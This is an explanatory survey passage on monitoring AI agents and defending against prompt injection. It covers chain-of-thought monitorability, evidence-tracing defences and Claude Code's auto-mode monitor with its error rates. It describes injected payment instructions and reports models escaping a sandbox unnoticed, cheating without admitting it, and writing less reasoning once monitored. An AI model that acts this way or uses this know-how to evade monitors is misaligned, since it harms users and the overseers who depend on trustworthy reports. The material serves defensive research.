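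OpenAI can risk showing its monitor everything partly because the monitor doesn't decide whether actions run. If an agent's explanation misleads it, the company misses an alert, whereas a monitor that had to approve the action first would have let it through. The drawback is delay. In the accounts assistant example, OpenAI's monitor might detect from the email and the assistant's reasoning that the account number came from an unverified message, but by then the £4,200 could have left the bank. OpenAI hopes to shorten the delay, and eventually perhaps to check actions before they run. A monitor that did this with access to the full session would face both of the dangers Anthropic tried to remove. It would also still be one OpenAI model judging another, which is a general weakness of supervision between agents.

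The full record is sensitive because it contains whatever the agent has read. OpenAI limits the exposure by showing people only the sessions that the monitor flags.

### When an agent decides to follow planted instructions

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning might catch a hijacking before the agent issues the harmful call, depending on when the agent decides to obey the planted text. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured when this decision happens on AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Task Shield was also tested. They replayed each episode exactly up to the step at which the agent had the planted text in its context, then let the agent continue four or eight times, collecting 18,091 continuations.

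If every continuation from a given point ends the same way, the outcome was already fixed when the agent read the text. If the endings differ, something later decided them. Let *p*(*s*) be the share of continuations from situation *s* in which the agent obeys the planted instruction, and let *ȳ* be the share over all situations. The part of the variation in outcomes that is fixed at reading time is

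V = Var[*p*(*s*)] / *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)

Suppose an agent obeys emails half the time overall. V is 1 if it always obeys certain emails and never obeys the rest, and 0 if it obeys each email in half of the continuations.

For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, V was 0.91 with its chain of thought switched off and 0.62 with it switched on. With reasoning on, a monitor that examines the context as the agent reads it can therefore account for at most 62 percent of the variation in what the agent does next. The agent settled the rest later, while reasoning, but on these figures most of the decision was still fixed when it read the context.

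Jia, Liu and colleagues then cut the reasoning off at various points and let the agent continue from each. In the banking tasks, 66 percent of the variation was fixed at reading time, 78 percent after the first 30 percent of the reasoning, and 87 percent after 70 percent of it. The agent's choice therefore formed gradually. Fixing the words already written changed what the agent was likely to do next, which indicates that the reasoning took part in the decision rather than only explaining it afterwards.

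The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. For SmolLM3, an even smaller model, V was 0.25 with or without reasoning. Reasoning also did not reliably make agents safer. It reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B from 42 to 32 percent, but raised it from 6 to 51 percent for a Nemotron model and from 62 to 80 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the results come from one benchmark and mostly from small models, so a company would have to repeat the measurement on the agent it uses.

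Not every monitor could tell from the first part of an agent's reasoning whether the agent would obey a planted instruction. Jia, Liu and colleagues gave each monitor that reasoning and the planted instruction, which a deployed monitor would not have. A monitor's score was how often it rated a run that went on to obey above one that went on to resist, when both started from the same situation. Guessing scores 0.5. Given 30 percent of the reasoning on the banking tasks, GPT-4o scored about 0.5, although the decision had by then formed far enough for an ideal monitor to score at least 0.78. Stronger monitors, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, fell significantly short of the ideal in only 3 of 18 comparisons.

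Sometimes the agent's reasoning gave no sign of the attack. In one run, the agent reasoned about a bill and an unclear request, never mentioned a password, and then followed the planted text and changed the account password. All the monitors that read this reasoning rated the run as almost certainly safe.

The same strong models did best when they judged the tool calls. GPT-5 and Claude scored between 0.97 and 1.00 when given the user's request, the material containing the injection and the calls the agent had issued. Jia, Liu and colleagues note that such a check is accurate but leaves no time to intervene. That is a problem for a defence that tries to steer the agent while it is still thinking, but not for a monitor that holds a payment back until it has reached a verdict.

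The successful judges read the material that Anthropic withholds, but their scores don't contradict Anthropic's reason for withholding it, which is that someone might try to deceive the monitor. The planted texts were standard attacks aimed at the agent, so the experiment shows how much the material helps a monitor that nobody is trying to deceive.

### How dependable visible reasoning still is

Monitors that read the chain of thought depend on the agent doing its thinking there. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gave a structural reason to expect this. Nearly all leading models use the transformer architecture, in which any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text at some point. A difficult plan would therefore leave some trace in the text, though a person or another model might not be able to understand it.

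In December 2025, OpenAI reported that monitoring chains of thought was substantially more effective than monitoring actions and final outputs alone in almost every setting it studied. In March 2026, it found that its models' reasoning was still generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

By the end of the year, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was reporting, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some of them were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

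*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report from the Chinese site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes tests in which AISI had models answer mathematics problems without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit among models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but a 40-minute problem has many steps, and deciding to pay an invoice to a new account takes few. The structural argument still holds for long enough tasks but now offers little assurance about short ones.

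AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this unprompted in ordinary use. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that they were being monitored.

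An agent that routinely takes unauthorised shortcuts may not mention them in its reasoning, even if it isn't trying to hide them. In separate tests, AISI found that every model it examined for cheating attempted to cheat at a task, often without reasoning about it in the chain of thought, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes by measuring how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. Models could do more without written reasoning after some changes of architecture, and when they had lower perplexity, which means that they predicted text more accurately before any further training. Their control over what they wrote could improve with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, and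 with training on text that other models had written. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. Developers train larger models to get more accurate prediction, so they can make reasoning less visible without intending to.

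The trend may be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. The reward involves no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case through training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. This is the most hopeful of these results, but better-written reasoning does not remove a model's ability to solve a problem without writing out any reasoning.

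Many companies could not use this evidence even if it were dependable, because they rent their models. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed vendors' documentation in May 2026 and found that OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic offered a full-text mode, but several of its most capable models omitted the reasoning by default. A company that deploys the accounts assistant may therefore have to choose among the other three ingredients.

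A monitor that sees only an agent's actions can still miss misbehaviour. AISI told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions without access to their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. It refused to try in 64 percent of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning.

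### Which view suits which threat

Showing the monitor only user messages and tool calls is the best choice against prompt injection when the monitor has the power to allow an action, because the attacker can write to the agent but has almost no way to write to the monitor. This narrow view works best when the attacker wants something the user would never have asked for. In Anthropic's comparison, the evidence also favors it for overeager actions. This is plausibly because the monitor can find what the user consented to in their messages and what is dangerous in the tool call, while the agent's explanation is the part most likely to mislead.

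An agent that makes an honest mistake, such as confusing two suppliers with similar names, can issue a well-formed call that fits the request. A monitor is unlikely to notice the error without the records the agent read. With a misaligned model, the reasoning may be the only evidence that a harmless-looking action is harmful, so the full record is worth having, as long as nobody treats clean reasoning as proof of good behaviour. Anthropic regards monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary, since each can catch misbehaviour that the other misses.

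A developer who wants both has to decide how to combine them. Let J₁ be a monitor that receives only *u* and *t*, and J₂ one that receives everything. The safer rule is to stop the action if either of them objects:

block if J₁(*u*, *t*) = block or J₂(*u*, *t*, *r*, *w*) = block

Under this rule, planted text or a persuasive agent can at worst keep J₂ from raising an alarm, and J₁ remains as strict as before. If J₂ could overrule J₁, anyone who persuaded J₂ could also get an action through that J₁ had stopped. The drawback is that the two monitors' false alarms add up, because a harmless payment now has to pass both.

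Even this pair could fail on the printer's email, because J₁ cannot distinguish the new account number from the old one, and the email gives J₂ a reasonable explanation for the new number. It would help to tell a monitor that the number came from an outside message and not from the supplier's record, which can be done without showing it any of the message.

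## Tracing an action back to what the agent read

The provenance of a value is the record of where it came from. For the £4,200 payment, it would show that the amount came from the printer's invoice and the account number from an email, and that the supplier's record has a different account number. Comparing the clerk's request with the payment call doesn't reveal any of this, so researchers have built monitors that try to work out what caused an action. Some rerun the step with part of the text removed, some search what the agent has read for evidence that justifies the action, and some track each value from when it enters the context.

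### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, call a task *context-dependent* if the correct next action depends on material the agent reads while it works. Let *u* be the user's request, *r* = (*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) the items the agent has read so far, and π the rule by which it chooses an action. The correct action is then

*a* = π(*u*, *r*)

and nobody can work out *a* from *u* alone. "Pay my latest electricity bill" is a context-dependent task, and so is paying this month's supplier invoices. An instruction to send $500 to a stated account is not, because it already contains everything the agent needs.

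A *context-aware injection* is planted text written for the task at hand. The attacker adds a payload *p* to an item *r*ⱼ, aiming at the decision that *r*ⱼ is supposed to inform:

*r̃*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ ⊕ *p*

Here ⊕ joins the two texts. The attack succeeds if the agent's next action is no longer equivalent to *a* for the task. In one of Weng and colleagues' examples, an electricity bill includes a note asking the agent to send the same amount to another account as a service charge. This note is harder to recognise as an attack than a command to ignore all previous instructions, because bills do include service charges. The fraudster's email to the accounts assistant is similar, except that the attacker wrote all of it.

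Weng and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentLure, by combining each of 40 context-dependent tasks in banking, travel, office work and messaging with eight kinds of attack, giving 320 cases. They ran the agent on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, first without a defence and then with each of eight earlier defences and with their own system, also called ARGUS.

| Defence | What it does | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Token use |
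|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% | 1.00× |
| Delimiters | Marks outside text with special symbols | 34.7% | 92.5% | 40.6% | 0.96× |
| Instructional prevention | Tells the agent to treat outside text as data | 33.1% | 90.0% | 40.0% | 0.95× |
| Sandwich | Repeats the request after every tool result | 18.8% | 75.0% | 22.8% | 14.11× |
| InjecGuard | Classifies text as injected or harmless | 12.8% | 90.0% | 28.1% | 1.56× |
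| ACE | Holds the agent to a plan made from the request | 11.6% | 80.0% | 35.3% | 1.26× |
| ToolFilter | Allows only tools that the request seems to need | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% | 0.81× |
| DRIFT | Checks tools and arguments against an expected plan | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% | 2.88× |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the request | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% | 1.27× |
| ARGUS | Audits the evidence for each action | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% | 1.24× |

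Marking outside text, or telling the agent to treat it as data, did not help at all. Weng and colleagues explain that the planted text looks like evidence for the task, so the agent uses it even when it comes with a warning. ToolFilter can't stop an attack that uses a tool the task requires. MELON stopped nearly every attack, but it also stopped many harmless tasks. The results without an attack come from only 40 tasks, so a single task changes the score by 2.5 percentage points, but MELON's loss of 11 tasks is too large to be due to chance.

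### Rerunning the step without part of the text

A counterfactual test changes one part of the context, reruns the agent and compares the actions from the two runs. MELON, published in 2025, masks the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call without the request, something it read must have caused the call, so MELON treats the call as injected.

That reasoning works when outside text should not prompt an action. On a context-dependent task, a payment request in an invoice may well prompt the agent to pay even if the clerk didn't ask it to, and the payment may still be correct. This probably explains why MELON blocked at least one action in 35 percent of AgentLure's harmless tasks.

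AgentSentry, the defence by Zhang and colleagues, reruns the agent's next step without the user's request and, separately, without the suspect text. Each time a tool returns something, the software saves the state of the session and replays the next step without carrying out any tool calls. In one replay, it replaces the user's request with a fixed audit question, which instructs the model to quote any passage meant to control the agent and give the action that passage would lead to. Ordinary software then deletes only the quoted passages. The step runs again on the cleaned material, once with the user's request and once with the audit question.

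Let *r*⁻ be the cleaned material, *v* the audit question, *a* the action the agent is about to take and *b* the action that the audit turned up. P(*a* | *u*, *r*) is the share of replays with request *u* and material *r* in which the agent proposes *a*. AgentSentry computes two differences:

*L* = P(*a* | *u*, *r*) − P(*a* | *u*, *r*⁻)

*K* = P(*b* | *v*, *r*) − P(*b* | *v*, *r*⁻)

If *L* is positive, the agent drops its action when the suspect passages are deleted, even though the request hasn't changed. If *K* is positive, the deleted passages carried the instruction that the audit found. AgentSentry raises an alarm when both are positive. It can also raise one when the influence of outside text grows over three successive steps, or when the agent proposes an action that an earlier audit found.

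In one test, the user asked the agent to arrange a lunch, and a calendar event's description contained a planted instruction to forward the user's unread emails to a stranger. The agent first proposed looking up a contact and creating the lunch event, and it still proposed both when the planted text was removed. It then proposed reading the unread emails, but only when the planted text was present. AgentSentry blocked that call and let the agent finish arranging the lunch using a cleaned version of what it had read.

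On AgentDojo, Zhang and colleagues tried 949 attacks on each of three models, and none succeeded. The agents completed 72 to 82 percent of the users' tasks under attack, compared with 40 to 58 percent without a defence. AgentSentry intervened in 2 to 5 percent of harmless tasks, whereas MELON intervened in 14 to 24 percent. In the office tasks, a version that stopped at the first alarm instead of letting the agent continue also blocked every attack, but it completed only 55 percent of the users' tasks, compared with 92 percent when the agent could continue.

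With replaying, a harmless task took 38 seconds on average instead of 17 and used two and a half times as many tokens. One caveat to the perfect score is that Weng and colleagues classify AgentDojo's tasks as ones in which the request already determines the action. When Zhang and colleagues built a harder test, in which planted text had to persist over longer stretches of work, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded.

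The printer's email would be a difficult case for AgentSentry, which would treat the honest email and the fraudulent one the same way. Its audit question does not count a factual claim as an attempt at control merely because the claim mentions a possible action, so a plain notice of new bank details might pass. If the audit did quote the notice, the payment to the new account would disappear from the replay and AgentSentry would raise an alarm.

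### Auditing the evidence for an action

ARGUS doesn't rerun the agent. It checks whether trustworthy material in the context is enough to justify the action, in these steps:

1. At the start, the software marks the developer's instructions and the user's request as benign. A model derives three limits from the request, which later keep the agent within the original task.
2. While the agent works, the software draws a graph. Arrows lead from the texts in the model's context to the action it chose, and from each action to whatever that action returned.
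3. When new text arrives, a model divides it into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. A passage is anomalous if it conflicts with the task or makes a claim that nothing earlier supports.
4. Before an action that would change something, a model traces each argument back through the graph to the passages that support it.
5. If an argument depends on an anomalous passage or has no traceable source, another check determines whether the benign passages alone would lead to the same argument.
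6. A final check compares the whole action with the three limits. If the action fails either check, ARGUS blocks it and gives the agent a hint, such as to verify the payee.

Weng and colleagues leave anomalous passages in the context. They first tried deleting them, but the agent then completed fewer tasks, because many such passages are harmless unless an action depends on them.

The labelling in step 3 contributes most of the protection. With it, 3.8 percent of the attacks on AgentLure succeeded, compared with 25.0 percent without it. Attackers who knew the complete design succeeded 5.9 percent of the time, even with the labelling. ARGUS is better at preventing damage than at helping the agent finish the user's task. The agent completed that task in only 34.1 percent of attacked cases, slightly fewer than with no defence.

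ARGUS would probably handle the printer's email well if the accounts assistant had also opened the supplier's record. The record supports the old account number, and nothing benign supports the new one, so step 5 should fail. ARGUS would then block the payment in both versions and tell the assistant to verify the payee, which is the right response to a change that nobody has confirmed. A company could make the assistant likely to open the record by telling it to do so before every payment.

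Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, combine an evidence audit with a counterfactual test. Whenever their agent chooses an action, it also predicts one to three tools that it might use next. The prediction doesn't restrict the agent, but a surprising choice of tool triggers an inquiry. The software retrieves the passages most closely related to the action and calculates how much each one favoured the unexpected tool. Let *f* be the tool the agent chose, *g* the likeliest of the predicted tools, *h* the history of the session and *h*∖*s* the same history without passage *s*. The score of the passage is

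Δ(*s*) = (1/|*f*|) log [P(*f* | *u*, *h*) / P(*f* | *u*, *h*∖*s*)] − (1/|*g*|) log [P(*g* | *u*, *h*) / P(*g* | *u*, *h*∖*s*)]

where |*f*| and |*g*| are the lengths of the tools' names in tokens. A positive score means that removing the passage hurts the unexpected tool more than the expected one. Those passages go to a verifier, a language model that decides whether they contain an injection. If they do, the software masks them, and the agent chooses again.

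When the agent picks a predicted tool, ActGuard checks the arguments. It searches earlier tool results for the passages most similar to an address, link or account number in the arguments, and sends those passages to the verifier. On a set of everyday tasks, 24.5 percent of attacks succeeded without this search and 3.0 percent with it.

Wang and colleagues tested ActGuard on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 attack cases. Its tasks are longer than AgentDojo's, and some require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, ActGuard cut the attack success rate from 51.1 to 2.1 percent. The agent completed 47.5 percent of its tasks under attack, close to the 46.7 percent it completed with no attack and no defence. With ActGuard, the average task took 106 seconds instead of 54, and token costs rose by about a quarter.

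A payment is an expected step for the accounts assistant, so ActGuard would search for the account number and find the printer's email. The verifier would then have to recognise a polite, ordinary message as an attack. This case is easier for ARGUS, which can stop the payment for lack of support without detecting any malice. However, ARGUS needs a model to read and label everything that comes in, whereas ActGuard's verifier reads only the session record and the few passages connected with the action.

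### Learned and enforced flows of data

AGENT-SENTRY, which is unrelated to AgentSentry, learns from past runs how data normally moves through an agent. Sequeira and colleagues recorded runs with and without attacks. From each run, they kept only which tools the agent read from before it acted and whether each argument came from the request or from a tool's result. The system finds each argument's source by matching text, with special rules for formats such as bank account numbers and email addresses.

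The software allows the action if the structure of the agent's current run appeared only in harmless runs, and blocks it if that structure appeared only in attacks. If the structure appeared in both or in neither, a language model compares the action with the request. That model receives the request and the tool calls but nothing the agent has read, a precaution Anthropic also takes against injection.

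Sequeira and colleagues tested the system on 6,733 recorded runs. After learning from all of them, it allowed 94.6 percent of the harmless runs and let through 9.5 percent of the attacks. After learning from only half, it allowed 79.6 percent of the harmless runs and let through 7.5 percent of the attacks. The second test still included the runs the system had learned from, so a company whose staff give their agents unfamiliar tasks should expect more false alarms than in that test.

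Banking was difficult even with full learning. Structure alone was not enough to decide 62 percent of the banking runs, and 13 percent of the attacks got through. For example, when an agent pays an account number found in an email, an honest run and a fraudulent one can have the same structure.

Other systems enforce rules about how data flows instead of learning how it flows. Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that in CaMeL (2025), a planner fixes the steps of the task before the agent reads any outside text. For the accounts assistant, the plan might be to open each invoice, extract the amount and the account number, and pay. A separate model with no tools reads the invoices and returns the values. As the software carries out the plan, it tags every value and checks the tags against a policy before each tool call. Planted text can't add a step to the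 plan, but it can still change a value, such as the account number.

FIDES (2025) labels messages and tool results by how far the organisation trusts them and how confidential they are. It allows a tool call only if the decision to make it was based on trusted input, so someone has to decide what to trust. If the organisation trusted only the supplier's record, FIDES would stop every payment, not just the one to the printer's new account, because the amounts come from invoices written outside the company.

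Labels of this kind are dependable because ordinary software attaches and checks them, but a plan made in advance often doesn't match what the agent goes on to do. In Wang and colleagues' tests, such plans matched the run in 10 to 16 percent of cases without an attack, and in none under attack. On AgentDyn, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed none of the users' tasks under attack, and it took 212 seconds per task.

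### Security relative to an agent that never obeys

Dongol proves what a monitor achieves however the model behaves, under stated assumptions, and checks every proof with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Benchmark results, by contrast, apply to particular attacks on particular models.

*Noninterference* is a strict standard for an agent with access to private data. It requires that nothing an attacker receives depend on the user's secrets. Useful agents can't meet it. For example, a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its user is free, even if the attacker sent the request. Dongol therefore compares the real agent with a *reference agent*, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but has a model that never obeys outside text.

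Each run *t* of an agent has secrets Sec(*t*), the private data that the agent reads from trusted sources. It also has attacker actions Act(*t*), the contents of the outside texts, and observations Obs(*t*), the calls that the attacker can see. Two runs *t*₁ and *t*₂ leak the secrets σ₁ and σ₂ if the attacker does the same thing in both runs but sees different results:

leak(*t*₁, *t*₂, σ₁, σ₂) means Sec(*t*₁) = σ₁, Sec(*t*₂) = σ₂, Act(*t*₁) = Act(*t*₂) and Obs(*t*₁) ≠ Obs(*t*₂)

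Let O be the real agent with its monitor and V the reference agent with the same monitor. O is *relatively secure* with respect to V if, for all completed finite runs *t*₁ and *t*₂ of O and all secrets σ₁ and σ₂,

leak(*t*₁, *t*₂, σ₁, σ₂) ⟹ V has completed finite runs *v*₁ and *v*₂ with leak(*v*₁, *v*₂, σ₁, σ₂), corr(*v*₁, *t*₁) and corr(*v*₂, *t*₂)

The condition corr requires the two runs to start with the same memory and trusted inputs, but the attacker's texts may differ between O and V. The definition allows planted text to make the assistant send the calendar to someone who could have obtained it with a genuine meeting request. The agent fails if planted text makes it send a password reset code, because no email would make the reference agent do that.

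Dongol's main theorem is about a monitor that, as soon as the agent first reads outside text, takes away every tool an injection could call and never gives any of them back. With this monitor, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan is and whichever instructions its model obeys. The proof assumes that each injection produces a single call, and that neither the secrets nor the monitor's replies influence when the model obeys. The proof covers the contents and order of the messages that reach the attacker, but not their timing or, in general, their number. If the monitor takes the tools away any later, the model has time to act on what it has read.

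The protection limits what the agent can do. The accounts assistant would lose its payment tool when it opened the first invoice. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent loses the tool as well. Even a monitor that refuses every call passes the test, so developers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

Adding a restriction can even change an agent's verdict from secure to insecure. Suppose an agent plans to email a secret to the attacker, and an injection makes it send the same secret through a web request. The agent is relatively secure, because the reference agent reveals the secret too. If the monitor now blocks email, the reference agent reveals nothing, but the injected web request still goes out. The real agent leaks no more than before, but it now fails because the standard is stricter.

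One of the design rules that Dongol draws from these proofs suits the accounts assistant better than withdrawing tools does. A user should approve an exact call, with all its arguments, instead of the next use of a tool. For a payment, the clerk would approve the payee, the account number and the amount together. However, the proofs apply only to leaks of information, so they don't cover a payment to the wrong account.

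### Watching system calls instead of tool calls

Monitors of tool calls can miss programs started by a script, because the call that runs the script doesn't mention them. In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) built Argus, a monitor that works in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Despite its name, it is unrelated to ARGUS.

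A program can't open a file, start another program or send data over the network without a system call, which is a request to the kernel. An attacker can reword an instruction or direct it at a different tool, but carrying it out still requires system calls. The agent also has little control over the kernel, so a hijacked agent can't easily switch the monitor off. Companies can attach Argus to an existing agent without changing the agent's code.

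System calls don't record what the user wanted, so Argus has to obtain the request separately. It copies the text that the agent sends to its model, just before the text is encrypted, and treats only the parts that match the user's own input as the request. A model then derives permissions from the request, such as reading one file or changing another. The kernel holds any attempt to send data, to alter or delete files outside the task's folder, or to interfere with other programs until the operation is authorised. Argus first checks for a matching permission, and if there is none, a language model judges the operation.

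Argus tracks provenance too. A program that reads a password file becomes "tainted", and the taint spreads to the programs it starts and the files it writes. A tainted program can send data freely only to destinations that the user's request covers. If Argus rejects an operation, it stops the program that attempted it and lets the agent continue the task.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with 126 attack scenarios, running each one five times and counting an attack as successful if it worked at least once. Argus reduced the success rate from 97.3 to 38.9 percent with GPT-5.1 as the agent, from 56.8 to 36.9 percent with GLM-5.2, from 55.9 to 27.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 8.1 percent to zero with Claude Opus 4.7. The agents completed almost as many tasks as they did without Argus. It raised no false alarms with two of the models, but it raised them in 27.9 percent of harmless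 runs with GLM-5.2. Attaching Argus takes about 21 milliseconds per session, and any operation that the language model must judge also has to wait for the verdict.

These results are weaker than those of ARGUS or ActGuard, though the tests are too different for a direct comparison. On the same scenarios with GPT-5.1, Argus stopped 61.1 percent of attacks and completed 98.2 percent of tasks, while CaMeL stopped 54.8 percent and completed 77.0 percent. Argus did best against attacks that ran commands or stole credentials. It did much worse against instructions planted in files, search results and web pages, because the resulting system calls resembled ordinary work.

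Argus would not distinguish a fraudulent payment from ordinary work. In both versions of the printer's email, the assistant opens a connection to the company's own bank, which the clerk's request covers. Argus authorises connections by their destination, so it would not check the account number inside the message. Kashyap and colleagues state that Argus's guarantees do not cover attacks made up entirely of authorised operations. System calls are the right place to monitor an agent that runs programs, but a company whose agent makes payments also needs a monitor that checks the arguments of tool calls.

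### A true origin and a false value

Provenance can show that an account number came from a certain email, but not that the account belongs to the printer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit for AgentSentry, whose replays test whether an action depends on suspect instructions, not whether a plausible value is true.

Weng and colleagues found the same limit in ARGUS. In one of their tests, a forged invoice was the only available evidence of where to send the money, yet every link from the request through the invoice to the payment was in order. They describe this as a failure of data integrity that auditing the agent's actions cannot fix by itself, and suggest adding signed records, checks on the sender and the issuer, and comparisons between records.

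Comparing records would expose the printer's new account number, but a company's own records can also be wrong. If a fraudster had persuaded a colleague to update the supplier's record last month, the false number would come from the assistant's most trusted source, and ARGUS would find good support for the payment. When a change of bank details enters the record, somebody has to confirm it through a channel the sender of the email doesn't control.

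## How deployed monitors decide, and how often they err

Many programmers now use a monitor that decides whether to allow each action their coding agent tries to take. Anthropic and OpenAI have described two such monitors in detail, auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex. Both use a language model to replace the person who used to approve actions, and neither traces values as the research systems above do.

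### How auto mode handles an action

Most of Claude Code's actions never reach the monitor. The design Anthropic published in March 2026 exempts file reads, searches, project edits and any action the user has allowed by a standing rule. The monitor judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files outside the project.

Many users had a standing rule that let Claude Code run any Python program without asking. Such a rule could have undermined this arrangement, because a Python program can do almost anything. Auto mode suspends broad rules like this and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

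The monitor is a separate language model that decides in one or two stages. In the first stage, it outputs a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model receives the same text again, ending instead with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second verdict is final. Because the two inputs are nearly identical, the software can reuse most of the computation, and the model writes out its reasoning only for flagged actions.

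At launch, the monitor had more than twenty rules against particular kinds of action, and Anthropic has since added many more. One newer rule blocks a sweeping deletion if the monitor can't determine from the record which folder the command would delete. The agent can clear the block by writing out the full path.

Anthropic has also begun to give the monitor facts that are missing from the user's messages and the tool calls. Before running a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the answer to the monitor. A company can also attach its own note to a tool result, and the monitor receives the note but not the result. If the accounts assistant ran on Claude Code, the company's software could compare each account number with the supplier's record and attach a note when they differ. The note would show the monitor that the printer's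 number is new, even though the monitor doesn't receive the email.

### Error rates

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions. The first column shows results for the quick yes-or-no stage alone, and the second for the complete monitor.

| Test set | Actions | Error | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
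| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the quick stage has flagged. It can release those actions but can't flag others, so it inevitably reduces false alarms and lets through more of the dangerous actions. Based on the figures in the table, it releases about 95 percent of the harmless actions it receives and about 11 percent of the overeager ones. That is worthwhile for a programmer who would otherwise face a false alarm every dozen actions, but it more than doubles the number of overeager actions missed.

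The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Such cases are scarce because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in real work and a person has to notice. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. With only 52 cases, the 17 percent miss rate (about 9 misses) has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent. The figures also describe an earlier version of the monitor, whose default model has changed since March from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

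### How many blocks are right

How likely a particular block is to be right depends on both error rates and on how common dangerous actions are. Let *d* be the share of reviewed actions that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The share of blocks that are right is

*d*(1 − *m*) / [*d*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *d*)*f*]

Suppose the monitor reviews 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. With a miss rate of 17 percent, it blocks 83 of the dangerous actions and lets 17 through. With a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, it also blocks about 400 of the 99,900 harmless actions. Roughly one in six of its 483 or so blocks is therefore correct.

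The quick stage alone would stop 93 of the dangerous actions but also block about 8,500 harmless ones, so only one block in 92 would be right. These false blocks are the practical reason to add the reasoning stage, even though more dangerous actions are missed with it.

If the true miss rate is anywhere from 9 to 30 percent, between 9 and 30 of the 100 dangerous actions get through, but the share of blocks that are right varies only from 15 to 19 percent. That share depends much more on how common dangerous actions are assumed to be. If only 10 in 100,000 actions were dangerous, about one block in fifty would be right.

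Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the monitor is useful. By the same arithmetic, at a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 reviewed actions has a 10 percent chance of at least one false alarm even if the agent does nothing wrong. The block rate therefore can't show whether the monitor is useful unless we also know how many of Gusto's blocks were correct.

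### After a refusal

A block should not end the session if five in six blocks are mistaken. In Anthropic's design, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry.

Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If false alarms were spread evenly at a rate of 0.4 percent, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 reviewed actions. False alarms probably cluster, though, since Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the monitor lacks information about the systems at the user's company.

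The limit on attempts matters because each retry is another chance to get through. If every attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17 percent chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would pass 43 percent of the time. Real attempts are less independent, since a monitor that blocked an action once will often block it again for the same reason. Even so, a change to Claude Code since March matters for runs with no user to ask. Claude Code originally ended such a run at the limit, but it now refuses the action and lets the agent carry on.

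A user can overrule most blocks by telling the agent that the action is allowed, but the permission must be specific and covers only that one action. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough, because the user has to name the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. These limits directly address the misjudged consent described earlier, although Anthropic has not published a new miss rate to show how well they work. For a few actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, no permission is enough, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

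### Codex Auto-review

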